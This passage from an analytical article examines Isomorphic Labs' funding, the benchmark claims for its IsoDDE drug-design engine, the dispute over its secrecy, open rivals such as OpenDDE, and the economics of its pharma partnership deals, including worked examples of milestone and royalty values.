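| Everything else, including staff and computing | $450 million a year, five times the estimated 2024 loss | $2.25 billion |
| Total | | $3.35 billion |

On these assumptions, Isomorphic could take its whole pipeline through mid-stage trials and still have $1.65 billion of the round left. It would also have whatever remains of the earlier rounds and some income from partners. Sifted reported that Lilly and Novartis together paid Isomorphic more than $80 million in 2024.

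The trials would use $1.1 billion, less than a quarter of the round. Isomorphic must therefore be planning a much larger pipeline, very heavy spending on computing and data, or a large reserve, and possibly all three.

A large Phase 3 trial can cost $300 million, so the remaining $1.65 billion would pay for only five. In 2025 Murdoch told Fortune that Isomorphic eventually aimed to license its own drugs to other companies after early trials, which would leave the buyer to pay for the later ones. With $5 billion, Isomorphic could wait longer before licensing a drug and ask a higher price, because a drug that has shown some benefit in patients is worth far more than one that has only passed a safety test. But waiting would also mean losing more on each drug that failed. The company has not said whether its plan has changed.

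### "Hundreds of drugs a year"

Hassabis told Bloomberg in November that Isomorphic was trying to build "a platform to do hundreds of drugs a year". In January, Lichtenberg had reported a goal of "dozens of drugs each year". Neither gave a target date.

The FDA's main drug centre approves about 50 new drugs a year from all companies combined. If Hassabis meant approved medicines, even 200 a year would be four times that number. At the average success rate of 12 per cent, Isomorphic would have to start trials of almost 1,700 drugs a year to get 200 approved. Even if half its drugs succeeded, a rate far higher than the industry has ever achieved, it would have to start trials of 400 a year. Hospitals would also have to find enough suitable patients for all those trials, which is already difficult for many diseases.

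He may instead have meant drugs that are ready for human testing, which is a more natural reading of "platform". That would still be a huge increase for a company with 20-odd programmes at various stages. If 200 of its drugs entered trials each year and succeeded at the average rate, 24 would win approval, about half as many as the FDA now approves in a year. At the $30 million per drug assumed above, the safety studies and Phase 1 trials alone would cost $6 billion a year. That is more than the Series C raised, so other companies would have to pay for most of this work.

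## How the drug design engine works and how it has tested

Isomorphic described part of IsoDDE in a 27-page technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*, published on 10 February 2026. The company published test results for the first four tasks in this table and none for the fifth.

| Task | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a small molecule | The protein's amino-acid sequence and the molecule's atoms and bonds | A 3D structure with the molecule in position |
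| Placing an antibody | The sequences of the antibody and its target | A 3D structure of the two together |
| Estimating binding affinity | The protein's sequence and the molecule's atoms and bonds | How tightly the two bind |
| Finding binding sites | The protein's sequence alone | The parts of the protein most likely to form a pocket for a drug |
| Searching for new molecules | A target and the properties chemists want | Proposed molecules to make and test |

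Unless otherwise noted, the IsoDDE scores below come from Clinlabint's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*, a trade-press summary of the technical report.

### How AlphaFold 3 generates a structure

Isomorphic has not published IsoDDE's design. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Jaderberg called the models "profoundly different" from other efforts. The best public guide to this kind of model is still the AlphaFold 3 method, which Isomorphic and Google DeepMind published.

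AlphaFold 3 starts from the amino acid sequence of each protein and the atoms and bonds of each small molecule. It usually treats each amino acid, and each atom of a small molecule, as one unit. It also looks up related proteins from other species. If two positions in a protein tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded shape, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too.

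The model then builds a table with an entry for every pair of units. Each entry is a list of numbers representing how the two units relate, including how far apart they are likely to be. A neural network refines the table many times. To keep the entries consistent, it updates each pair using the two units' relationships to other units. For example, if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C.

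The last stage is diffusion, the method behind many image generators. The model places all the atoms at random and moves them in steps towards a plausible structure, using the table as a guide. The developers trained it by shifting the atoms in known structures by random amounts and having it recover the original positions.

A different random start, or seed, can produce a different structure. Users therefore run the model several times and keep the structure it gives the highest confidence score.

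AlphaFold 3 predicts a static structure and does not simulate how the molecules move or estimate how tightly they bind. It learned from structures that laboratories had already solved. Adrian Stecuła, who leads a machine-learning group at Isomorphic, said in IEEE Spectrum's *How a Google DeepMind Spin-Off Hunts Hidden Drug Targets* that its accuracy falls as a protein's pocket becomes less like those in its training data. This is a serious weakness in drug design, because a drug that works in a new way may need to bind to a pocket that nobody has seen before.

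### Placing a small molecule in a protein

Researchers judge a predicted position by comparing it with one that a laboratory has measured, usually by X-ray crystallography. They line up the two copies of the protein and measure how far each atom of the small molecule is from its true place. The usual summary is the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD):

RMSD = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n]

Here d₁ to dₙ are the distances for the molecule's n atoms, in ångströms (Å). One ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart. If three atoms are out of place by 1, 1 and 3 Å, the RMSD is about 1.9 Å.

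A prediction normally passes if its RMSD is below 2 Å, which *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026) describes as standard practice. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) also required a score above 0.8 on lDDT-PLI, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the predicted distances between the molecule and the nearby protein match the real ones.

Isomorphic's headline result comes from Runs N' Poses, a benchmark that Peter Škrinjar and colleagues created in 2025. It contains about 2,600 structures of proteins bound to small molecules, all published after AlphaFold 3's training cutoff. The researchers grouped them by their similarity to structures from before the cutoff, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the hardest group, with similarity scores of 0 to 20, IsoDDE succeeded in 50 per cent of cases and AlphaFold 3 in 23.3 per cent.

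One of those hard cases involves NKG2D, a protein on immune cells. A small molecule binds in a pocket between two copies of the protein, and the pocket is closed when the molecule is absent. According to Isomorphic Labs (2026), IsoDDE predicted the structure correctly and AlphaFold 3 failed. To succeed, a model must predict how the protein changes shape around the molecule as well as where the molecule binds.

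The advantage was much smaller on FoldBench, an independent benchmark with a more typical mix of complexes. IsoDDE succeeded on 76 per cent of the protein–small molecule pairs, against 65 per cent for AlphaFold 3. Most of the improvement therefore seems to be on unfamiliar molecules and pockets, where drug designers would most want it.

Even so, IsoDDE was wrong in half of the hardest cases. A chemist who relied on a wrong position could spend weeks altering the wrong part of a molecule, so a laboratory would still want to check important predictions by experiment. The benchmark also includes only pairs known to bind, so a high score is no evidence that a model can find the few molecules that bind among a large number of candidates.

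### Placing an antibody on its target

An antibody grips its target mainly with six flexible loops. One loop, CDR-H3, varies the most from one antibody to the next and is the hardest to predict. Evolutionary history offers little help, because the body makes new antibodies within days, and an antibody and its target have not usually evolved together.

The standard measure of how accurately a model predicts the structure of two bound proteins is DockQ, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of true contacts between the proteins that the model predicts correctly with two measures of how far the predicted parts are out of place. A score of at least 0.23 is acceptable, meaning the proteins are in roughly the right position and orientation, and a score above 0.8 is high quality.

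Isomorphic assembled 334 antibody–target complexes that had little similarity to the training data.

| Result on the 334 complexes | IsoDDE | AlphaFold 3 | Boltz-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DockQ above 0.8 | 39% | 17% | 2% |
| CDR-H3 loop within 2 Å | 70% | 58% | 43% |

Isomorphic advertised a 19.8-fold improvement on the first measure over Boltz-2, an open model that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) helped to develop and released in 2025. The ratio is so large because Boltz-2 predicted only about seven of the 334 complexes to that standard, while IsoDDE predicted about 130. Boltz-2 was also a weak baseline for this task. Its predecessor, Boltz-1, scored half as well as another open model, Protenix-v1, in a later antibody test. The 2.3-fold gain over AlphaFold 3 is the more useful comparison.

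IsoDDE's predictions improved when Isomorphic spent more computing time on each complex. With 1,000 random seeds, the share of high-quality predictions rose from 39 to 59 per cent, and the share of accurate CDR-H3 loops from 70 to 84 per cent. A company can run that many seeds for a few promising antibodies, but not for every one it considers.

These results are for antibodies that already exist. Designing a new one is harder because the model has to find a sequence that will bind, and Isomorphic has not published a test of that.

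### Estimating binding affinity

Chemists usually express binding affinity as a dissociation constant, Kd. This is the concentration of free drug at which half of the target molecules have a drug molecule attached, so a lower Kd means tighter binding. It corresponds to an energy:

ΔG = RT ln Kd

ΔG is the change in free energy when the drug binds, R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature and Kd is in moles per litre. At room temperature, RT is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). A drug with a Kd of 1 nanomolar (10⁻⁹ moles per litre) therefore has a ΔG of about −12.3 kcal/mol.

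Each tenfold change in Kd changes ΔG by only about 1.4 kcal/mol. Improving a molecule's binding a thousandfold, from 1 micromolar to 1 nanomolar, changes ΔG by about 4.1 kcal/mol, so a model with a typical error of 1.4 kcal/mol would often rank similar molecules in the wrong order.

The established way to make such estimates is free-energy perturbation (FEP). FEP software simulates the atoms' motion while gradually turning one molecule into another, once in the protein and once in water. The difference between the two energy changes shows which molecule binds more tightly. The method is slow and needs a good starting structure of the protein. *Boltz-2* reported coming close to FEP's accuracy with at least 1,000 times less computing.

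Isomorphic used Pearson correlation to compare predicted and measured affinities on three public benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise exactly in line with the measurements, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The Boltz-2 figures come from *Deep Learning for Protein-Ligand Binding*, a technical blog post.

| Benchmark | What it contains | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
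| FEP+ 4 | Series of similar molecules for four proteins | 0.85 | 0.78 for FEP+, a commercial physics-based program |
| OpenFE | A broader set of several hundred molecules | 0.73 | 0.72 for FEP+, 0.62 for Boltz-2 |
| CASP16 | 140 protein–molecule pairs on two targets | 0.75 | 0.65 for Boltz-2 |

The claim that IsoDDE beats physics-based methods rests mainly on the four proteins in the first row. On the broader OpenFE set, IsoDDE and FEP+ performed almost equally well. That result is still valuable if it holds for new projects, because IsoDDE ran much faster and did not need an experimental structure. It could then help with proteins for which FEP is impractical.

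On OpenFE, Boltz-2's predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the measurements (the squared correlation), compared with 52% for FEP+ and 53% for IsoDDE. The computational chemist David Pearlman, whom the blog post quotes, said the gap between Boltz-2 and FEP+ could be the difference between "intriguing, yes please" and "sorry, next".

CASP16 was a blind contest in 2024, in which the organisers withheld the measurements until everyone had submitted predictions. The best entrant scored 0.54. Isomorphic and the Boltz-2 team ran their models on the same problems after the contest, so its rules don't guarantee that they made their predictions without access to the measurements.

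All three benchmarks may also be easier than a real project. Models of this kind are commonly trained on public databases of measured affinities, and molecules in a test set can closely resemble those in the training data. In *Nesso-1*, Shenoy, Errington and colleagues (2026) found that OpenFE and CASP16 consist largely of chemistry similar to the training data of models that use the main public databases. They warned against using such tests to make broad comparisons with FEP.

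Shenoy and Errington's team, at the drug company Recursion and its research arm Valence Labs, also tried its own model on newer data from OpenBind, the consortium that Isomorphic lists among its data sources. The model beat the other AI models tested but did only modestly better than ranking the molecules by weight. Heavier molecules often bind more tightly because they touch more of the protein, so a model can score quite well without learning much about a particular target.

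Isomorphic divided its own test molecules into groups with low, medium and high similarity to the training data, and IsoDDE's accuracy was about the same in all three. If the model were mainly recalling similar molecules, its accuracy should have fallen in the low-similarity group. But outsiders would need the list of training molecules to check the grouping.

### Finding hidden binding sites

Most small-molecule drugs bind in a pocket on the surface of their target protein. Some pockets are cryptic, meaning they open only when the right molecule binds, so they cannot be seen in the empty protein. Laboratories can look for them by soaking protein crystals in small chemical fragments and checking where the fragments stick, but this is slow and requires crystallizing the protein. Isomorphic says IsoDDE identifies cryptic pockets in seconds, with performance approaching that of such experiments.

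The company tested IsoDDE on proteins whose structures were published after the model's training cutoff. Given only each protein's sequence, the model ranked its amino acids by how likely they were to touch a drug. The company scored the rankings by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when the amino acids in the pocket where the drug binds rank above the others, and is 1 for a perfect ranking. IsoDDE scored 0.75, and P2Rank, a widely used open program, scored 0.51.

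On cryptic sites, IsoDDE scored only 0.17 and P2Rank 0.10. A score of 0.17 is far from reliable, but it may still be useful for deciding which experiments to run, because random guessing would score very low. Only a small part of a protein lines any one pocket.

That score is relevant to Isomorphic's best-known example of a hidden site, which is on cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. Thalidomide and related cancer drugs bind to cereblon in a pocket that researchers have known about for roughly 15 years. In January 2026, Dippon and colleagues reported a second, cryptic pocket elsewhere on the protein. Isomorphic then gave IsoDDE cereblon's sequence, and the model located both pockets.

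The company next supplied two molecules, and IsoDDE placed each in the correct pocket. The RMSD was 0.12 Å for lenalidomide, a relative of thalidomide, and 0.33 Å for SB-405483, which binds in the new pocket. Both errors are about as small as the uncertainty in a good crystal structure. The lenalidomide result is less surprising, because laboratories had published structures of such drugs in the old pocket for years, so SB-405483 is the more meaningful test.

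Stecuła told IEEE Spectrum that nobody had disclosed this pocket before the January paper. If IsoDDE's training data did not include the pocket, the result is impressive. But Isomorphic ran the test after the answer was public and chose which example to show. The average score on cryptic sites suggests that many other examples would have looked worse.

### Searching for new molecules

IsoDDE uses its predictions to score and refine its own designs. Scientists then decide which ones to make, according to Isomorphic's technology page, *An engine built for the scale of the problem*. In November the company added that the prediction models work with "proprietary agents", which are AI programs that can plan and carry out a series of steps.

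Jaderberg had worked on game-playing agents at DeepMind, including AlphaStar, which learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II. In 2025 he discussed applying similar ideas to molecules in *The Quest to ‘Solve All Diseases’ with AI*, a podcast interview with Sequoia Capital, which later co-led the Series C. A game agent can try a move and see the result in the game, but an agent that designs drugs has to rely on predictions for most of its attempts because making and testing every molecule would take too long.

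Boltz-2 takes about 20 seconds to estimate one affinity, so screening a million molecules would take about 230 days on one processor, or less than six hours on 1,000. Shenoy and Errington's model takes about a second per molecule. Isomorphic's claim that it can search in days is therefore plausible, although the company has not published IsoDDE's running time for this task.

The larger problem is that a search tends to find the model's mistakes. Suppose 100 of a million molecules are good, and the model gives high scores to all 100 but also to one in every 1,000 of the rest. The chemists would get about 1,100 high-scoring molecules, of which only 100 were good. Testing 1,100 molecules is far better than testing a million, but most of them would fail in the laboratory.

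New designs are also likely to differ from the molecules in the training data, and models usually make more errors on such molecules. The hardest group in Runs N' Poses therefore matters a great deal to Isomorphic's plans, because an engine that works only on familiar chemistry would mostly find drugs resembling existing ones.

According to 新智元, Jaderberg wrote in his September essay that laboratory experiments had confirmed good drug-like properties in new molecules from the engine, and that some had revealed new biological mechanisms. These results would be better evidence than any computer benchmark, but outside chemists cannot yet check them.

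### The dispute over secrecy

Outside scientists were impressed by the February results and frustrated by how little Isomorphic explained. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who works on open versions of AlphaFold, compared the advance to an "AlphaFold4". He was most struck by the predictions for unfamiliar molecules, which he said suggested the company had done "something pretty novel", but he added that "we know nothing of the details". James Fraser of the University of California, San Francisco, told Endpoints News that the results had "seemed far beyond other groups".

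The most basic objection is that nobody outside Isomorphic and its partners can run IsoDDE. The newsletter post *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* pointed out that even a web service would have let other researchers check the claims without receiving the model. Isomorphic could also enter a blind contest and submit only its predictions, without revealing how it made them.

A company that runs its own tests can also choose which results to report, which competing methods to include and how much computing to use. Outsiders built several of the benchmarks Isomorphic used, which limits this problem, but Isomorphic built the 334-complex antibody test itself. Ramy Farid, chief executive of Schrödinger, which sells FEP+, said that the report gave too little detail about the comparison with physics-based methods and "could easily lead to incorrect conclusions". He has a commercial interest in that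 comparison, but the missing details matter regardless.

The training data is the hardest part of the dispute to settle. Pat Walters, a veteran computational chemist, told Endpoints News that data leaks easily between the training and test sets of models like this, and that Isomorphic had not described how it separated them. *STORM* (2026), which presents another affinity model, left IsoDDE out of its comparisons because Isomorphic had given a cutoff date for its training data but not the contents, so a better score might simply reflect better data.

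Private data could give IsoDDE an advantage even if Isomorphic kept to its cutoff date. Drug companies have many unpublished structures of proteins with molecules bound to them, and a test complex unlike any public structure might closely resemble one of these. Diego del Alamo, a computational biologist at Takeda, noted that Isomorphic had made extensive efforts to gain access to such data, and that nobody outside the company could tell how much it had helped.

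Jaderberg has replied to some of this. He told Scientific American that the advance came from "a combination of compute, data [and] algorithms" and that the company had no plans to reveal the recipe, though he hoped the results would spur on other teams. He also said that Isomorphic had built versions of IsoDDE, separate from the one in the technical report, that used other data sources, including for work with partners.

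That makes it less likely that partners' confidential data produced the published scores, but does not rule out licensed data. Michael Schaarschmidt, the company's director of machine learning, said its data strategy covered public data, synthetic data and sources it would try to license. He told Endpoints News that the gains came from many small improvements and "some real big changes" to the model's design.

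Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2 and now runs the organisation Boltz, doubted that private data was essential, because his own team was making large gains with public data. If he is right, the results are more likely to be genuine, but they should also be easier for competitors to match. If IsoDDE does depend on private data, it would be harder for rivals to copy, and its scores would be a poorer guide to how it will do on targets without such data.

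### Open and rival models

In July 2026 the Chinese-led OpenDDE project at Aureka AI Research released an open model and described it in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026). The team claimed "IsoDDE-level" accuracy in predicting structures, but its evidence is mostly about antibodies. On FoldBench's antibody test, OpenDDE predicted 70 per cent of the complexes acceptably, against 76 per cent for IsoDDE and 48 per cent for AlphaFold 3. The test has only about 170 complexes, so OpenDDE trailed IsoDDE by roughly ten.

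OpenDDE follows AlphaFold 3's general design, with a larger network for refining the table of pairs and an extra stage that works on smaller pieces of each molecule. The team assembled a test set of 164 recent antibody complexes that could not have been in earlier models' training data. OpenDDE succeeded on 66.4 per cent of the interfaces, compared with 51 per cent for the best of the other open models. The test did not include IsoDDE because the team had no access to it.

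OpenDDE still seems weak at choosing between its own predictions. On FoldBench, it would have scored 82 per cent if someone who knew the answers had picked its best attempt each time. Running it with many more seeds raised the share of its top-ranked predictions that were high quality only from about 28 to 34 per cent. IsoDDE gained 20 percentage points from 1,000 seeds on its own antibody test. The test sets differ, but the results suggest that IsoDDE is better at ranking its predictions.

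OpenDDE's training took about 414,000 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost less than $1 million, excluding salaries, failed experiments and data preparation. The figure is uncomfortable for investors who had just put $5 billion into Isomorphic, because within five months of the technical report, a team with far less money had come close to one of its main results and given the model away.

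The OpenDDE team does not claim the same for small molecules. It found little connection between a model's accuracy on pairs of proteins and on small molecules, and it did not optimise OpenDDE for placing small molecules or ranking their affinity. IsoDDE's results impressed outsiders most in those areas, and Isomorphic's work so far has focused mainly on small molecules.

Open affinity models have improved more in speed than in accuracy. Nesso-1, from Recursion and Valence Labs, matches or beats Boltz-2 and runs more than ten times faster, without predicting the position of every atom. The team noted earlier findings that Boltz-2's affinity estimates can be unrelated to how well it places the molecule, which suggests that it partly relies on general patterns in the chemistry. Whether IsoDDE has the same weakness is unknown.

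IsoDDE's commercial rivals are also hard to assess. Chai Discovery's Chai-2, Nabla Bio's JAM, Iambic's NeuralPLexer3 and the affinity model TerraBind are proprietary, and TerraBind has few published benchmark results. Isomorphic may well lead these rivals, as Endpoints News judged in February, but the companies have not run their models on a common set of unseen problems.

### Failures that binding predictions do not prevent

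A target can turn out to be wrong for several reasons. The protein may result from the disease rather than cause it, or the body may have another way to do the protein's job when a drug blocks it. The protein may also matter only early in the disease, before most patients see a doctor. IsoDDE's published tests do not show whether a target is the right one, because each begins with a protein someone has already chosen.

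The potential gain from better molecules is therefore limited. Suppose 100 drugs enter trials, 12 win approval, and 40 of the 88 failures are due to a wrong target. Even if better design prevented all 48 other failures, only 60 drugs would succeed. If it prevented a quarter of them, 24 would succeed. Doubling the industry's success rate in this way would be worth a great deal, but 76 drugs would still fail.

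Some drugs fail because the gut does not absorb them, the liver breaks them down too quickly, or they never reach the diseased tissue. Stecuła said that a drug designer needs to predict many such properties besides binding, and that Isomorphic has undisclosed models for some of them. Dubach, in *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds*, suggested that after results like IsoDDE's, binding may no longer be the main obstacle in computational drug design.

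Better binding predictions could make some drugs safer. In WIRED's *AI-Designed Drugs by a DeepMind Spinoff Are Headed to Human Trials*, Jaderberg said that Isomorphic's molecules are so potent that patients could take much lower doses and have fewer side effects. This is reasonable for side effects caused by a drug binding to the wrong proteins. If a molecule binds its target 100 times more tightly but binds other proteins no more tightly, a lower dose should leave most of those other proteins unbound.

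Greater potency would not make a drug safer if the harm comes from blocking the target itself. Many cancer drugs block proteins that healthy cells also need, and a more potent drug blocks them in healthy tissue too. The dose would be smaller, but a dose high enough to stop the tumour could still do much the same harm.

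## What drug companies pay Isomorphic

Four large drug companies have signed research deals with Isomorphic: Eli Lilly, Novartis, Johnson & Johnson, and Merck (MSD). Their chemists can make and test the molecules that IsoDDE proposes, so they know far more than outsiders about how good the designs are. The amounts they agree to pay are therefore useful evidence of how well IsoDDE works.

Deals like these usually involve three kinds of payment. The drug company pays an upfront sum at signing, which its partner normally keeps whatever happens. It makes milestone payments only if a project reaches agreed steps, such as the start of a trial or an approval. It also pays royalties, a percentage of net sales, if a drug reaches the market.

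Royalties are often tiered, meaning the percentage rises with annual sales. Suppose the rate is 5 per cent on the first $500 million of a year's sales, 8 per cent on the next $500 million and 11 per cent on anything above that. A drug with sales of $2 billion would then generate $175 million in royalties that year, or just under 9 per cent of sales.

| Announced | Partner | Scope | Upfront | Maximum milestones | Royalties |
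|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January 2024 | Eli Lilly | Small molecules, several targets | $45 million | $1.7 billion | Up to low double digits |
| 7 January 2024 | Novartis | Small molecules, three targets | $37.5 million | $1.2 billion | Mid-single to low double digits |
| 18 February 2025 | Novartis (expansion) | Up to three more programmes | Same terms, no amount given | Same terms, no amount given | Same terms |
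| 20 January 2026 | Johnson & Johnson | Several targets, small molecules and biologics | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| 19 November 2026 | Merck | Small molecules, one cancer target | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Tiered, rates not disclosed |

### From Lilly to Merck

Isomorphic announced its first two deals on the same day in January 2024, but Sifted reported that it had signed them in the last quarter of 2023. AlphaFold 3 was still unreleased. The company's 2023 accounts included only $583,000 of income from the two contracts, probably because companies generally count an upfront payment as income gradually, as they do the work.

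The Lilly deal covers small molecules against "multiple targets", but Isomorphic Labs (2024) did not say how many. Novartis chose three targets and, according to Isomorphic Labs' release on that deal (2024), agreed to pay some of the research costs on top of the upfront sum.

Thirteen months later Novartis extended its contract to add up to three programmes "on the same financial terms as the original agreement" (Isomorphic Labs, 2025). That could mean Novartis pays another $37.5 million at once, or $12.5 million as it adds each programme. Marshall, Novartis's head of biomedical research, said the company had picked "particularly challenging targets" for the first three programmes. She said the work had explored kinds of molecule that traditional methods could not reach.

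The Johnson & Johnson deal was the first to include biologics. Isomorphic Labs (2026) said its engine could also design peptides (short chains of amino acids) and molecular glues (small molecules that make two proteins stick together). Isomorphic makes the predictions and designs on computers, while Johnson & Johnson runs the laboratory tests and develops the programmes further. The companies signed at least three weeks before Isomorphic published its technical report on IsoDDE, so Johnson & Johnson presumably relied on private evidence.

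Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced the Merck deal two days after the Series C. Contracts like this usually take months to negotiate, so the new investors may well have known about the deal when they agreed on a price.

### How the Merck deal works

Merck and Isomorphic are looking for small molecules against one cancer target, which they called strategically important but did not name. Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. Merck supplies data, Isomorphic runs IsoDDE with it and delivers molecular designs, and Merck is responsible for the work from the preclinical stage onwards.

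| Stage | Who does the work | What Merck may owe Isomorphic |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | Both | Upfront payment |
| Design | Isomorphic, using Merck's data | Research milestones |
| Preclinical tests and human trials | Merck | Development milestones |
| Approval | Merck | Regulatory milestones |
| Manufacture and sale | Merck | Commercial milestones and royalties |

The data could help a good deal. A drug company that has already worked on a target may have tested thousands of molecules against it, including many failures it never published. A model trained on those results should make better predictions about similar molecules.

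*MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* (Robinson, 2026) reported that Merck is sharing only selected datasets. Neither company has said whether Isomorphic can use what its models learn from this data in other projects. The right to do so could be worth more to Isomorphic than the upfront payment, but Merck has good reason to refuse it because Isomorphic works with three of Merck's competitors and has its own cancer programmes.

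Merck carries most of the financial risk. If the designs fail in the laboratory, Merck loses the upfront payment and its chemists' time, while Isomorphic loses staff time and computing that the upfront payment may not cover. If a drug fails in Phase 3, Merck may have spent several hundred million dollars on it. Isomorphic would receive no later payments but would keep those it had received. In exchange, Merck keeps most of the revenue if the drug succeeds.

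The contract gives Isomorphic the option to take on more of the risk by paying part of the development costs in return for higher royalties. Suppose a Phase 3 trial costs $300 million and Isomorphic pays a quarter of it, $75 million, for an extra five percentage points of royalty. If the drug sold $1 billion a year for ten years, the extra royalties would total $500 million. Isomorphic would profit on average if the drug had more than a 15 per cent chance of reaching those sales, ignoring the delay before the royalties arrive.

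A drug that has done well in Phase 2 normally has a better chance of approval than that, but an average drug entering Phase 1 does not. The option is therefore much more valuable if Isomorphic can wait for Phase 2 results before deciding, but the companies have not said when it has to choose. The Series C makes the option easier to afford, since $75 million would have matched Isomorphic's entire loss for 2023 but is only 1.5 per cent of the $5 billion raised.

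Merck needs new cancer drugs. Its best-selling cancer drug, Keytruda, brought in about $25 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Robinson, and important American patents on it expire in 2028. But a molecule still being designed in late 2026 is unlikely to be on sale before the mid-2030s, so this project will not make up for the sales Keytruda loses when those patents expire. Merck also has more than 15 other cancer drug candidates in development.

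### What the headline totals are worth

When it announced the first two deals, Isomorphic Labs (2024) said they could be worth "nearly $3 billion" before royalties. Of that, $82.5 million was upfront and $2.9 billion depended on milestones, so less than 3 per cent was certain.

The Novartis deal is the easiest to examine because Isomorphic disclosed the number of targets. Novartis may pay up to $1.2 billion in milestones on three targets, an average of $400 million each. The payment schedule is secret, so the one below is invented, with the largest payments at the end, as is usual. Each programme is assumed to have an even chance of reaching Phase 1 and then a 12 per cent chance of approval, the figure Isomorphic has cited for drugs entering trials.

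| Step | Payment per target | Chance of reaching it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 begins | $10 million | 50% | $5.0 million |
| Phase 2 begins | $20 million | 30% | $6.0 million |
| Phase 3 begins | $40 million | 9% | $3.6 million |
| Approval | $130 million | 6% | $7.8 million |
| Sales targets met | $200 million | 3% | $6.0 million |
| Total | $400 million | | $28.4 million |

For three targets, the expected milestone payments come to about $85 million. Adding the $37.5 million upfront payment gives $123 million, about a tenth of the $1.24 billion maximum. Actual payments could differ widely from this average, because on these odds there is an 83 per cent chance that none of the three programmes produces an approved drug.

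Most of the money would also arrive late. If the five payments came 3, 5, 7, 11 and 15 years after signing, and each year of delay reduced a payment's value to Isomorphic by 10 per cent, the expected milestones would be worth about $40 million at signing, roughly the same as the upfront payment.

If Isomorphic's molecules got through Phase 2 twice as often as average, the chance of every later payment would double. The expected total, without any allowance for delay, would rise from $123 million to $175 million, which is still only 14 per cent of the maximum. The molecules could also do worse than average, because Novartis chose hard targets. Rebecca Paul, who works on drug design at Isomorphic, said in the company's *Ambitious challenges demand pioneering collaborations* that some targets had had "exceptional scientists working on them for 10 years or more".

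The headline total leaves out royalties, which could be worth more than the milestones. A drug selling $1 billion a year for ten years at an average royalty of 8 per cent would bring in $800 million, twice the maximum milestones for one target. With a 6 per cent chance of approval, royalties would add $48 million per target to the expected value, or $144 million for all three. This estimate is generous, because many approved drugs never sell $1 billion a year and royalties would arrive after all the other payments.

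### How much the partners have committed

In May 2026 Isomorphic Labs called its deals with Novartis, Lilly and Johnson & Johnson "a significant validation" of its approach. The Novartis expansion is the best support for that claim, because Novartis had worked with Isomorphic for a year and seen its molecules before it agreed to more programmes. A company signing for the first time relies partly on Isomorphic's reputation. Still, the expansion is for "up to three" programmes, which suggests that Novartis could add fewer.

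Lilly has not announced an expansion in almost three years. It may not have needed one, since its first contract could cover many targets.

The sums are small for companies of this size. Merck takes in about $92 million a day from Keytruda alone, more than Lilly and Novartis together paid Isomorphic upfront. At that price, a drug company can try an AI partner on a few difficult targets without changing its own research plans, and stop if the designs disappoint. Merck, for example, committed to only one target.

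The upfront payments may be small because Isomorphic accepted less cash at signing in return for higher milestone payments or royalties, not because the partners have doubts. That would make sense for a company with Alphabet's backing. Merck and Johnson & Johnson may have paid much more upfront than the first two partners did. But Isomorphic disclosed the first two partners' upfront payments in 2024 and did not disclose Merck's or Johnson & Johnson's in 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether its price has risen as its models have improved.

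Drug companies have given Isomorphic far less money than its investors have. The disclosed upfront payments total $82.5 million, or 1.65 per cent of the $5 billion round. If the Novartis expansion brought in another $37.5 million, and Johnson & Johnson and Merck each paid as much as Lilly, the total would be $210 million, or about 4 per cent of the round. That would cover less than six months of staff, computing and other costs outside trials, at the $450 million a year assumed earlier. The investors must therefore expect most of their return to come from future drugs, whether Isomorphic's own or its partners', rather than from design fees.

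Isomorphic has not reported a milestone payment from any partner or named a molecule from a partnered programme. When Jaderberg said in May that the engine was "hitting key milestones", he was talking about internal programmes, for which no drug company owes Isomorphic anything. In November, Isomorphic did not say which partners' programmes had produced its positive preclinical results, or whether those results had triggered a payment.

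Three years is a short time to work on a hard target, and the partners have the usual reasons for secrecy. But at the two-year pace Hassabis hoped for in 2024, the first Lilly and Novartis programmes should have produced molecules ready for formal safety studies by early 2026. If either company decided to pay for those studies, that would be much stronger evidence than another signed deal, because the company would be spending its own money on a particular Isomorphic molecule.

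## How AI-designed drugs have done in human trials

Isomorphic has no results from patients, so the closest evidence comes from other companies that have used AI or related software to find drugs. Several of those drugs have been through Phase 2. One has finished Phase 3, although its developers relied mainly on physics-based simulation and are wary of calling it an AI drug.

### The usual odds

A drug's chance of success depends heavily on the disease. Wong, Siah and Lo, then at MIT, analysed trials from 2000 to 2015, and *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* gives their main results. Of all drugs and vaccines that entered trials, 13.8 per cent succeeded. The figure was 3.4 per cent for cancer drugs and 20.9 per cent for everything else. A September 2026 review, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, also puts a cancer drug's chance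 of getting through all three phases below 5 per cent.

The overall figure is close to the 12 per cent that Isomorphic has cited, but the company works largely on cancer and immunology. At the 3.4 per cent success rate for cancer drugs, 20 drugs entering Phase 1 would yield an average of 0.7 approvals, compared with about four for 20 drugs against other diseases. Isomorphic has not said how its programmes divide between cancer and other diseases.

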